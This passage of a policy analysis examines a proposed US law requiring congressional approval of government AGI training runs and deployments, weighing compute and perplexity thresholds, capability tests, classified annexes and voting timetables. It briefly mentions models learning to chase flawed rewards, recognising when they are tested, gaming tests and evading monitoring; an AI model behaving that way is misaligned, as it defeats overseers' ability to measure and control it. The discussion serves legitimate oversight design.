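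The statute could also use effective compute to set how often Congress votes as a project grows. AI companies have used it to schedule their own safety tests. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the companies' 2025 frameworks set the interval at every doubling for OpenAI, every fourfold increase for Anthropic and every sixfold increase for Google DeepMind. The table applies these steps to a project that already has approval for 10^26 and wants to reach 10^29, a thousandfold increase. The last two columns assume that algorithms improve threefold a year.

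| Size of step | Votes from 10^26 to 10^29 | Months per step from better algorithms alone | Months per step if the project also quadruples its computing each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3 | 25 | 11 |
| Sixfold | about 4 | 20 | 9 |
| Fourfold | about 5 | 15 | 7 |
| Twofold | about 10 | 8 | 3 |

With tenfold steps, members would approve a model far beyond anything anyone had tested. Doublings would bring a fast-growing project back to Congress about every three months. Fourfold steps seem a reasonable compromise, requiring about two votes a year for such a project.

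But somebody has to estimate the efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues put the halving time at five to fourteen months. Over two years, that makes the 10^27 run equivalent to between about 3.6 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 operations, and a laboratory that wanted to avoid a vote would choose whichever estimate helped it. If Congress instead wrote a schedule into the law that lowered the line by a factor of three every year, a line that began at 10^25 would fall to about 4 × 10^22 after five years. That is less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, so Congress would be voting on small research projects. The illustrative bill therefore counts actual operations and relies on tests to catch a model that is unusually capable for its size.

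### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies should compare models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms without anyone having to estimate their effect.

Most of a language model's initial training, called pretraining, consists of predicting the next token. For each token in a test passage, the model gives a probability to the one that actually comes next. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

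log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69, and lower values of both are better.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, which predicts "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 that month, according to 机器之心. At the rate of about 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in roughly eleven weeks.

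Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. A statute would have to specify all three.

One advantage of using perplexity for a vote before training is that engineers can often forecast it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from test runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A laboratory could include its forecast in its request to Congress and stop the run if the model turned out better than predicted.

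Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's own loss figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. According to the figures Kaplan used, as given by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

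Other evidence supports this objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's curve that almost all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) examines 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts that the leading companies' closed models can be assumed to behave similarly, but if they do, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

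Kaplan's second objection is that developers could deliberately raise a model's perplexity. Customers do not choose models for their low loss, so a company could change the last part of pretraining to worsen the score, then recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet could be extremely capable. They think outside auditors would catch crude tricks like this, and they support a perplexity limit alongside other measures.

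Average loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their averages are 0.77 and 0.56. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead removes most of the problem, and a single government project could in any case compare its models with their own predecessors.

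The third objection is that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. A flawed reward teaches a model to pursue a high score rather than the intended goal, and Anthropic believes that flawed rewards contributed to some recent incidents. In the company's automated audits, larger models also misbehaved less than smaller ones from the same generation, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan accepts, because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite concern, that better pretraining lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down for people to read. Nobody has yet shown which danger is greater.

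Perplexity would therefore be more useful for informing members of Congress than as the legal threshold for a vote. With a perplexity forecast in the President's submission, members could see an unusual jump coming. But if the statute relied on perplexity alone, a project could improve an existing model without limit.

### Testing what a model can do

Tests of the finished model measure more directly what Congress cares about. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan would track overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much a model speeds up AI research. These tests cannot be done before training begins, but laboratories can save copies of the model during a run and test those. The words "or continue" in clause (a) would require them to stop if a copy crossed the threshold.

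Defining the threshold for a vote is hard. AI companies have tried to define similar thresholds in their own safety frameworks, but Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that only xAI had specified which tests it would use for dangerous capabilities. Even xAI had not said what scores would trigger a particular response. A fixed list of abilities also becomes outdated quickly. The Sanders bill, for example, listed traits that commercial products already had.

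Congress could use a relative test, requiring a vote whenever a government model is likely to outperform every model that the public can buy. The threshold would rise automatically as public models improve. This test also fits the main reason for a vote, the danger that a few officials will control a more capable model than anyone else has. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best public model scored 179.4 on the company's index in November 2026, while its best internal model scored 186.3. A government model at 186 would need a vote on this ground, but one at 178 would not.

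One weakness of the test is that scores depend on how the tester sets up the model. Anthropic, for example, tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the version available to the public. Another is that laboratory officials could submit a deliberately weakened copy. The loss of sales would discourage a company from doing this with a product, but a secret government project has no customers.

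The bill has the Secretary of Commerce choose the tests and requires them to be public, so that companies and outside researchers can run the same ones. Giving the choice to Congress's own Government Accountability Office would be risky, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

> (2) "Covered run" means training that:
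>
> (A) uses 10^25 or more operations, counted under paragraph (3); or
>
> (B) is likely to produce, or has produced, a model that outscores every publicly sold model on tests that the Secretary of Commerce publishes.
>
> A run is not covered if it uses no more operations than a run that Congress approved in the past year. A submission may not request a run more than four times as large as the largest that Congress has approved. If Congress has approved none, the limit is 10^26 operations.

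Without the exemption for repeats, a laboratory would need a new vote each time it restarted a failed run. The exemption lasts only a year because the same number of operations will produce a better model later. This also weakens the fourfold limit. If the project waits a year between requests, four times the operations could mean twelve times the effective compute.

### Splitting a run, or replacing it

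A laboratory could try to stay below 10^25 operations in several ways. It could train one model in stages and call each stage a separate run. It could train several parts independently and merge them. Or it could start from a model that somebody else has trained, perhaps one that is free to download, and do only the reinforcement learning itself.

Distillation is a less obvious case, in which a large teacher model writes millions of worked answers and a smaller student model learns to imitate them. Training the student may take little computation because the teacher's training already produced most of the knowledge. If the law counted only the student's operations, the government could train on the output of a company's best model and report a small run.

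The remedy is to count the earlier work as well, but taken literally this would cover almost everything. A veterans' hospital that adapts a commercial model to sort its letters would inherit the 10^26 operations behind that model and need an Act of Congress. European Union guidelines face a similar problem over when a company that modifies a model takes on the legal duties of its original developer. As a rule of thumb, they use a third of the original training compute. That would be too generous here, because a project could add 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to a 10^26 model without a vote. The illustrative bill sets a much lower allowance:

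> (3) Operations used for reinforcement learning or to produce training data count towards a run. If the run itself uses more than 10^24 operations, the operations used to produce any earlier model that it starts from or learns from also count. Runs that contribute to the same model count as one.

An agency would need to run about a thousand of the 2024 chips for a month to use up 10^24 operations, far more than the hospital would need. A skilful team might still produce an unusually capable model within the allowance, and Congress would then have to rely on the comparison with public models in paragraph (2)(B) to identify it.

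No definition of training covers extra computing at the time of use, because the model's parameters don't change. A developer can make the same model more effective by letting it reason for longer, try a problem a thousand times and keep the best answer, or work as ten thousand copies at once. Congress can control this only through its approval of deployments, so members should insist that each submission state how much computing the model may use.

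Research would continue after a refusal. Larsen and colleagues warn that a limit on training lets unused improvements in algorithms accumulate, so that progress jumps when the limit ends. If Congress refused a run of 10^27 operations and the President asked again a year later, the new request might list the same number of operations but be for a model that would have needed three times as many a year earlier. Members would need to ask what had changed since the first request.

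### Uses inside the government

S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". That definition suits a company that sells AI, but a government project could use its model internally for years without deploying it under this definition. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a largely favourable review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the bill for not requiring any disclosure before training or internal use.

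The gap matters because developers use their best models internally first. In November 2026 the strongest model in use at Anthropic was one that the public could not buy. Internal use also carries risks of its own. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions that staff could misuse a model, spies could steal it, or the model itself could speed up AI research beyond what people can follow. The illustrative bill therefore defines deployment by what the model does and who can use it:

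> (4) "Covered deployment" means any use of a model that came from a covered run or meets paragraph (2)(B):
>
> (A) to design or train other AI models;
>
> (B) to plan or carry out military, intelligence or police operations;
>
> (C) to run power, payment, communications or other essential systems without a person's approval of each action;
>
> (D) by more than two agencies or more than 1,000 people; or
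>
> (E) by the public or a private company.
>
> If one submission describes several uses of one model, those uses count as one deployment.

Use in AI research comes first because it can make the next run possible sooner than members expected when they approved the last one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that the share of model development done by AI deserves at least as much attention as performance scores. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested keeping a new model out of AI research for some days after training, while evaluators examine it. Subparagraph (A) would extend that wait until Congress votes. The drawback is that the laboratory's engineers would have to work with older or commercial models in the meantime, while a rival's engineers might not.

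The military and police category covers operations, so the Pentagon could use the model for payroll without a vote if few enough people had access. Scheduling bomber maintenance is harder to classify, because it is routine administration in peacetime but helps determine which bombers can fly in a war. Lawyers would argue about such uses however Congress worded the statute.

For essential systems, the condition about human approval distinguishes advice from control. An engineer could ask the model how to balance the electricity grid, but the model could not change the settings itself. The distinction weakens if the engineer approves hundreds of suggestions an hour without reading them.

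Subparagraph (D) counts agencies and users because a widely used system is hard to switch off. But it would miss the most worrying case, in which five officials keep the model to themselves. The other subparagraphs therefore have no minimum number of users, and a model that helps five people direct the police needs a vote under (B).

The definition also covers models that the government did not train. If an intelligence agency borrowed a company's unreleased model and used it to analyse intercepted messages, paragraph (2)(B) would apply as long as no model on public sale was better. Once the company released the model to everyone, the agency could use it without a vote.

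### Moving the line

Some of the figures Congress chooses will be wrong within a few years. S. 2938 lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but the new definition takes effect only after "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law". This requirement complies with *Chadha* and prevents an administration from escaping the law by redefining its terms. But the old definition remains in force if Congress does nothing, and the bill has no expedited procedure to force a vote. Since many leading models already fall below 10^26 operations, delay would leave them outside the law.

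An agency could change the threshold faster than Congress, but it might move it in the wrong direction. In the defence authorisation law for 1998, Congress required exporters to notify the government before they sold computers above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to countries such as China and Russia. The President could raise this threshold 180 days after reporting to Congress. By January 2002, Presidents Clinton and Bush had raised it to 190,000 million, with good reason, since ordinary business servers had passed the old limit. For AI training, the threshold should usually fall as algorithms improve, but a President who wants to avoid a vote will prefer to raise it.

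The illustrative bill treats the two directions differently:

> (5) The Secretary of Commerce may by rule lower the figures in paragraphs (2) and (3) or add uses to paragraph (4), and may withdraw that rule. Any other change to this clause requires an Act of Congress.

A Secretary serving a President eager for AGI will probably never use this power. A more cautious administration could use it within months, and its successor could at most restore the figures Congress enacted. Hastings-Woodhouse would give technical decisions to an expert board instead.

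Raising the computing threshold deserves at least as much debate as approving a run. If Congress raised it from 10^25 to 10^28, a single vote would exempt every run below the new threshold from the computing test, including runs not yet planned or described to Congress.

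## Debating and voting on a classified programme

An enacted joint resolution is public, but the size of a government training run, the model's abilities and its known risks may all be secret. Officials told three House leaders about the atomic bomb project in February 1944 and four senators that June, but nearly every other member of Congress voted to fund it without knowing what the money was for. Clause (d) has to let every member understand what they are voting on without revealing the project's secrets to rival states.

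### How Congress handles secrets now

Either house can clear its chamber and debate in secret. In the Senate, one senator makes the motion, another seconds it, and the doors close at once. In the House, a member must announce that they have confidential information, and a majority must agree to hear it. Only members and a few essential staff remain. The transcript stays sealed unless the chamber votes to release it, and a member who reveals what happened can face penalties from a fine to expulsion. The Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* counts 57 such sessions in the Senate from 1929 to 2014, but only four in the House since 1830.

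Several of the Senate's closed sessions concerned weapons, including the Trident submarine and the neutron bomb. On July 17, 1969, senators discussed an anti-missile system in closed session. Less than three weeks later, an amendment to stop its deployment failed on a tie in a public vote. The House's closed session in July 1983 also preceded public votes, on covert aid to the Contras. A secret debate can therefore lead to an open vote, but members can share only what they already know, because a closed session does not oblige the executive to tell them anything. A House majority can also refuse to hold a closed session, as it did in 2006, when the subject was intelligence on Iraq, and three times in one day in May 2007.

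Congress also passes laws with secret parts. Section 102 of a typical intelligence authorisation act authorises funding for the spy agencies in the amounts listed in a classified schedule. The intelligence committees write the schedule, and the House committee normally invites all representatives to read it in a secure room before they vote. All 535 members could therefore know what they were voting on if each house opened the schedule to them, but few read it. When the Boston Globe surveyed representatives in 2006, nearly all had voted on that year's bill without reading its secret provisions.

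A classified annex is a longer document that explains the sums and tells agencies how to spend them. Committee members and their cleared staff know its contents, and other members can usually ask to see it. Most annexes accompany a committee's report and are not law, but agencies tend to follow them because the same committees set next year's budget. Several defence authorisation laws of the 1990s made the annex's conditions binding by incorporating it into the act.

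The Pentagon's most sensitive projects are special access programmes, which admit only people on an approved list, whatever their clearance. Under 10 U.S.C. 119, the Defense Department must send the armed services and appropriations committees a yearly report briefly describing each programme, its milestones and its cost. It must also notify the committees at least 30 days before starting a new programme. If the Secretary of Defense decides that including certain details would harm national security, only the chair and senior minority member of each committee receive them. A similar law covers the nuclear weapons agency inside the Department of Energy, whose laboratories might host an AGI project. Neither law gives the committees a vote, and most other members of Congress may never learn that a programme exists.

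Even fewer people may be told about a covert action, an operation to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. Under 50 U.S.C. 3093, the President must approve the operation in a written finding and must normally report the finding to the two intelligence committees before it starts. In "extraordinary circumstances" the President may tell only eight people: the two party leaders in each house and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. Under a neighbouring section, the operation does not need the committees' approval. Training a model in Tennessee would not be covert action, but using it to spread propaganda abroad could be.

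Such a narrow briefing is a poor basis for a decision. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret warrantless surveillance programme. The rules barred him from consulting his staff. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme, much less endorse it.

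Committees can keep information from their colleagues too. In February 2011 the Justice Department sent both intelligence committees a classified paper on the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, so that every member of Congress could read it before voting to renew the law behind the programme. The Senate committee told other senators that the paper was available. The House committee offered briefings but did not share the paper. The House renewed the law that May, and many newly elected members voted for it without having seen the paper.

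### A public vote on a secret document

The illustrative bill takes the public act and secret schedule from intelligence law, but it gives members a right to read the secret part that doesn't depend on a committee:

> (d) CLASSIFIED SUBMISSION. (1) To request approval, the President must send both houses a numbered submission, consisting of a public statement and a classified annex. The timetable in clause (e) starts when the submission is complete.
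>
> (2) The public statement must name the agency in charge, summarise the evaluator's conclusions and, for a deployment, list every category of use under clause (c)(4), including any police use inside the United States.
>
> (3) The annex must state:
>
> (A) the maximum number of operations the run may use, or the maximum computing the deployed model may use;
>
> (B) what the model can do or will probably be able to do, with the supporting test results or forecasts;
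>
> (C) who may instruct or alter the model, and how the project checks for hidden instructions;
>
> (D) the known risks, any serious incidents with earlier models, and any written dissent by the project's staff; and
>
> (E) what has changed since Congress last refused a similar request.
>
> The annex may omit the model's parameters, its code and other details that would help a reader copy it.
>
> (4) Every member of Congress may read the annex from the day it arrives, as may up to 15 cleared technical staff chosen by each party's leader in each house. No agency may refuse them on the ground that they do not need to know. Each house must publish the names of the members who read the annex before the vote.
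>
> (5) The Comptroller General must hire an independent evaluator, who has the same access as the project's own safety staff. The evaluator's full report goes into the annex unedited and must list any evidence the project withheld.
>
> (6) The limits in the annex bind everyone whom clause (a) covers. The President must correct any error in the submission within seven days of discovering it. An approval is void if officials obtained it by making a material statement they knew to be false.
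>
> (7) The annex becomes public after four years, except for the details that paragraph (3) allows it to omit and any others that would help a reader copy the model.

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and the executive branch grants them. An administration could process those clearances slowly and leave Congress without technical readers. Party leaders should choose the 60 staff members as soon as the Act passes, long before the first submission. Most committee lawyers could not judge a perplexity forecast or notice that a test was too easy, so at least some of the 60 need to have trained large models.

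The published list of readers is meant to deal with the problem the Globe found. The list reveals nothing about the project, but a challenger at the next election could use it to ask why a representative approved the run without opening the file. A member could still sign in and only skim the file. In the House, the majority can refuse a closed session, so the House should also adopt a rule allowing a tenth of its members to demand one before any vote on a submission.

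Somebody must decide whether a submission is complete. If the leaders of each house decide, they control only when their own chamber's debate begins, which is a matter of internal procedure and raises no problem under *Chadha*. They could misuse this power by declaring a complete submission incomplete, or they could accept one with gaps. If both houses then pass the resolution and the President signs it, a court would almost certainly treat the approval as valid despite the gaps, because the resolution is the newer law.

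### The objection from secret law

A resolution that approves a run "within the limits stated" in a secret annex gives the force of law to words that the public cannot read. Legal scholar Dakota Rudesill's *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015), which examines this practice in all three branches of government, found that references to classified documents in public laws had risen sharply, and concluded that the charge of secret law was well founded. Its definition of secret law, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, covers any binding legal authority that the government classifies or otherwise withholds from the public. Just Security's *It's Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law* notes that critics aim the charge mostly at secret court opinions on surveillance and secret Justice Department opinions.

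The telephone records programme is the clearest warning for an AGI statute. The public law allowed the FBI to demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A court had secretly accepted that this could mean the records of nearly every call in the country. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme, told the Senate in May 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out, but the secrecy rules stopped him from explaining why. Edward Snowden's leaks made the programme public in 2013, and Congress ended it two years later. Members of the intelligence committees had known about it for years, but they had faced no pressure from voters because voters didn't know it existed.

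Intelligence officials reject the label for classified annexes. In a letter that appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI*, Robert Litt, then general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, wrote that the annex to an intelligence bill does not have the force of law. He pointed to section 102, which gives legal effect to the schedule of sums. That distinction supports the officials' position on ordinary annexes, though an agency that ignores one risks its budget. The same argument does not cover clause (d), which deliberately makes the annex binding. Without binding limits, officials could get approval for a modest training run and then carry out a much larger one.

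A better reply is that the secret part of the approval restrains officials, who can all read it, so no private citizen could break it by accident. The ban, the thresholds, each member's vote and the fact that the government asked for approval all stay public. This works well for training, but less well for a deployment in which police use the model on citizens, who have an obvious interest in knowing what Congress allowed. Paragraph (2) therefore puts every category of use in the public statement, though the details of an investigation could remain in the annex.

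In a 2016 brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Rudesill proposed that Congress see all secret law, and that such law expire or become public after a short period, such as four years. Approval of a deployment already lapses after two years under clause (b). Paragraph (7) applies the four-year limit on secrecy to the annex, so voters could eventually compare what members read with how they voted. By then, some of those members would have left office, and the model might already be widely deployed.

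### When the President withholds information

The President largely controls what counts as secret. The classification system rests mainly on executive orders, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court remarked that the President's authority over national security information comes primarily from the Constitution and does not depend on a statute. Administrations quote that remark when Congress demands documents. A law that simply ordered the President to hand over an annex might lead to years of argument about whether Congress can require it.

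Under an approval requirement, if the President refuses to send the test results, members can keep the run illegal by refusing to vote. Congress does not have to win a lawsuit or hold anyone in contempt. The people who want the run need to satisfy its sceptics, so they have a reason to reveal more than they otherwise would.

A legislature that cannot block a project can struggle to get information about it, as a British committee is now finding. METR had assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the company removed much of the evidence from the published version. In November 2026 the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused in a letter of December 4, saying the redacted material could help other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work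 hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic can continue its work whatever it answers, whereas an American project under clause (a) could not begin a covered run until the members were satisfied with what they had read.

A president who needs Congress's votes may still give it poor information, and members may not read what they are given. In September 2002 President George W. Bush wanted Congress to authorise force against Iraq, but the intelligence agencies had not written a full assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, so Democratic senators demanded one. The agencies produced a classified estimate of more than 90 pages in about three weeks, and members could read it before the vote. According to the Washington Post, no more than six senators read past the five-page summary. Both houses authorised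 force by large margins. The estimate's central claim, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was wrong, and a public version had left out many of its caveats.

Members might approve an AGI training run on trust, for the same reasons. The annex would be long and technical, the President would say that China was close behind, and most members of the President's party would want to help the President. Officials can also declassify a favourable test result the day before the vote, while an opponent who knows of a worse result in the annex cannot mention it outside a closed session.

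Paragraph (6) deals with deliberate lies, and it is already a crime to lie in a document that a statute requires someone to submit to Congress. But the Iraq estimate was mostly an honest mistake, and an overconfident forecast of a model's behaviour would probably be one too. Voiding the approval would not help in that case. The evaluator and the dissenting staff are more useful, because they can show members before the vote where the official forecast is weak.

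The incentive also disappears if the President never asks Congress. Members cannot withhold approval to get information about a run they don't know exists, and secrecy would make it hard for anyone to sue. Clause (d) is useful only if enough engineers, auditors and contracting officers know the law and would report a run that lacks a submission number.

### What an independent evaluator adds

A judgement about risk can depend on parts of a document that the public does not see, as METR's review of an Anthropic report shows. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and kept a fuller version for internal use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because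 the models were not yet capable enough. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Such examples could decide a member's vote on deployment, because safety may depend on monitoring.

METR found a similar gap when it studied the report's section on automated research. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The public sentence was defensible, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two. After studying the private report and other internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)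 that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An administration describing a run just under one of the bill's limits would be tempted to leave out how close it was in the same way.

An evaluator's terms of access and publication matter as much as its skill. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's own account, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. Anthropic has since given METR more freedom. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential facts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration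 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, but METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

Paragraph (5) gives the government's evaluator that right and also lets members and their technical staff read the whole report. The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, can hire the evaluator despite *Bowsher v. Synar*, because the evaluator only informs Congress and does not decide which runs the law covers. There is no finished model to test before a training vote, so the evaluator would have to check the forecast, examine earlier models and question the engineers.

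A trustworthy evaluator may still be wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies may train models to do well on existing tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence along with their verdicts. This is a serious difficulty for any secret project, because sixty staff and one evaluator would have to do the work of a whole scientific field. If they all missed the same flaw, no outsider could point it out.

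### Leaks and signals to rival states

Under clause (d), up to 595 people in Congress could read the annex, and some of them might disclose what it says. The Constitution makes this hard to punish. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed the rest in its record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that nobody could prosecute him for this, because the Constitution protects what members say in legislative business. Only the Senate could have disciplined him.

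But a large project has many more insiders than Congress has members. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the first plutonium bomb, was a physicist at Los Alamos. An engineer inside an AGI project could steal the model itself, while a senator could reveal only what the annex contains. Since paragraph (3) lets the project omit the parameters, code and training methods, a rival would learn from a leaked annex how capable the American model is, but not how to build it. That would still be valuable to the rival, because a government that learns a method has worked may spend far more money on finding it.

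Even without a leak, the public vote reveals an upper limit on the size of each approved run. A foreign analyst who counts the votes could work out from clause (c)'s fourfold limit that the third approved run can use at most 1.6 × 10^27 operations and the fourth at most 6.4 × 10^27. The analyst would not know whether the runs were that large. Satellite images of data centers and power lines would give a rough idea of the scale anyway.

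Congress could also keep the vote secret, as it did in January 1811, when it met behind closed doors and authorised President Madison to occupy East Florida under certain conditions. The government did not publish that law until 1818. Approving an AGI run in secret would avoid alarming China on the day of the vote, but it would badly weaken clause (a). An official who ordered an engineer to begin could claim that a secret resolution existed, and the engineer would have no way to check.

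A public approval could still provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned of, or lead a rival to speed up its own project. A public refusal is harder to interpret. Beijing might see it as restraint and feel less need to hurry, or see it as a chance to get ahead. It would also have to guess whether the President was obeying the law.

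## How fast Congress acts and how fast AI is developed

Clause (e) of the illustrative bill has to set how long Congress may take to act on a submission. A very short deadline would make members vote before reading the annex, but with no deadline, a project could wait for most of a year.

### How long Congress takes

The table shows the days between a President's request and the signing of the law for seven measures.

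| Measure | Request | Signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation of force after the September 11 attacks | September 12, 2001 | September 18, 2001 | 6 |
| Bank rescue | September 20, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 13 |
| Aid to Ukraine | April 28, 2022 | May 21, 2022 | 23 |
| Nuclear agreement with India | September 10, 2008 | October 8, 2008 | 28 |
| Nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain | February 15, 2002 | July 23, 2002 | 158 |
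| Aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan | October 20, 2023 | April 24, 2024 | 187 |
| Defence authorisation for 2024 | March 9, 2023 | December 22, 2023 | 288 |

Congress moved fastest when every member could see the emergency. Even so, in 2001 it took the time to remove wording that would have let the President use force to pre-empt any future terrorism. In 2008 the House first rejected the bank rescue, by 228 to 205. The Dow Jones share index fell 777 points that day, and the House reversed itself four days later. A request to train a model would seldom put Congress under that kind of pressure.

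The 28 days for the India agreement are misleading because the two governments had announced the deal in 2005 and Congress had set its terms in a 2006 law. A first AGI submission would have no such history. The second Ukraine request was also urgent, but it stalled over immigration policy. After the Senate passed a version in February 2024, the Speaker of the House held it back for two months. The defence authorisation is routine business, which Congress usually finishes in December regardless of when the request was made.

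Recesses and elections add to the delay. Both houses usually leave Washington for most of August and, in election years, for most of October. On August 31, 2013, President Obama asked Congress for authority to strike Syria, but members were not due back until September 9. By then Russia was proposing a deal on Syria's chemical weapons, and neither house voted on the request. Every pending bill also lapses when a Congress ends, in January of each odd-numbered year.

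### Forcing a vote by a fixed day

An ordinary bill can stall in committee, on the Senate floor, or between the two houses if they pass different texts. An expedited procedure removes these obstacles one at a time:

> (e) TIMETABLE. (1) Within two days after a complete submission arrives, the leaders of each house must introduce the joint resolution. If they do not, any member may.
>
> (2) Committees have 15 days to report the resolution. If they have not reported it by then, it goes to the floor.
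>
> (3) Any member may then move to take it up, and the house must vote on that motion without debate. Debate on the resolution may last at most 20 hours, divided equally between supporters and opponents. Nobody may amend or postpone the resolution.
>
> (4) Each house must hold its final vote by the 30th calendar day, even during a recess. If the other house has already passed the resolution, it votes on that text.
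>
> (5) If a Congress ends before both houses have voted, the 30 days start again when the next Congress meets.
>
> (6) The President may file a submission up to six months before the run or deployment is due to begin. If the project later expects abilities beyond those in the annex, the President must file a new submission.
>
> (7) Officials must pause an approved run if a saved copy of the model shows abilities beyond those in the annex. The run may resume only after a new approval.
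>
> (8) Paragraphs (1) to (5) are rules of each house, and either house may change them for itself at any time.

The right of any member to force a vote comes from a 1982 law that applied to Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, where the government wanted to bury nuclear waste. The law let Nevada object to the site, and only a joint resolution could overrule the objection. The governor objected 52 days after the President chose the site, and Congress then took 106 days to overrule him. The Senate majority leader, Tom Daschle, opposed the site and would not call a vote. But the law let any senator move to take up the resolution, so Republicans made the motion and won it by 60 to 39.

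The procedure makes approval faster and easier, since 41 senators can no longer block a training run. Opponents would dislike this, but without it a determined minority could turn the approval requirement into a permanent ban. Counting calendar days also lets a President file on August 1, hoping that few members will return from the August recess to read the annex.

Paragraph (8) would be true even if the statute left it out, because the Constitution lets each house set its own rules. In April 2008 President Bush sent Congress a trade agreement with Colombia under a law that guaranteed a vote by a deadline. Two days later the House voted 224 to 195 to stop the deadline from applying to that agreement, and Congress did not approve it until October 2011. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule under which the remaining days of that year's session did not count as calendar days. The rule kept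 members from forcing a vote to end an emergency that President Trump had used to justify some of his tariffs.

The tariff manoeuvre helped the President because the emergency continued until Congress ended it. Under clause (a), a house that used the same manoeuvre to suspend the 30-day deadline would hurt the President by blocking the training run without a vote.

### How long AI development takes

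Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months no longer make sense. For a fixed finishing date, a longer run gets more computing time but has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. In a simple model, the effective computing from a run of L years is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

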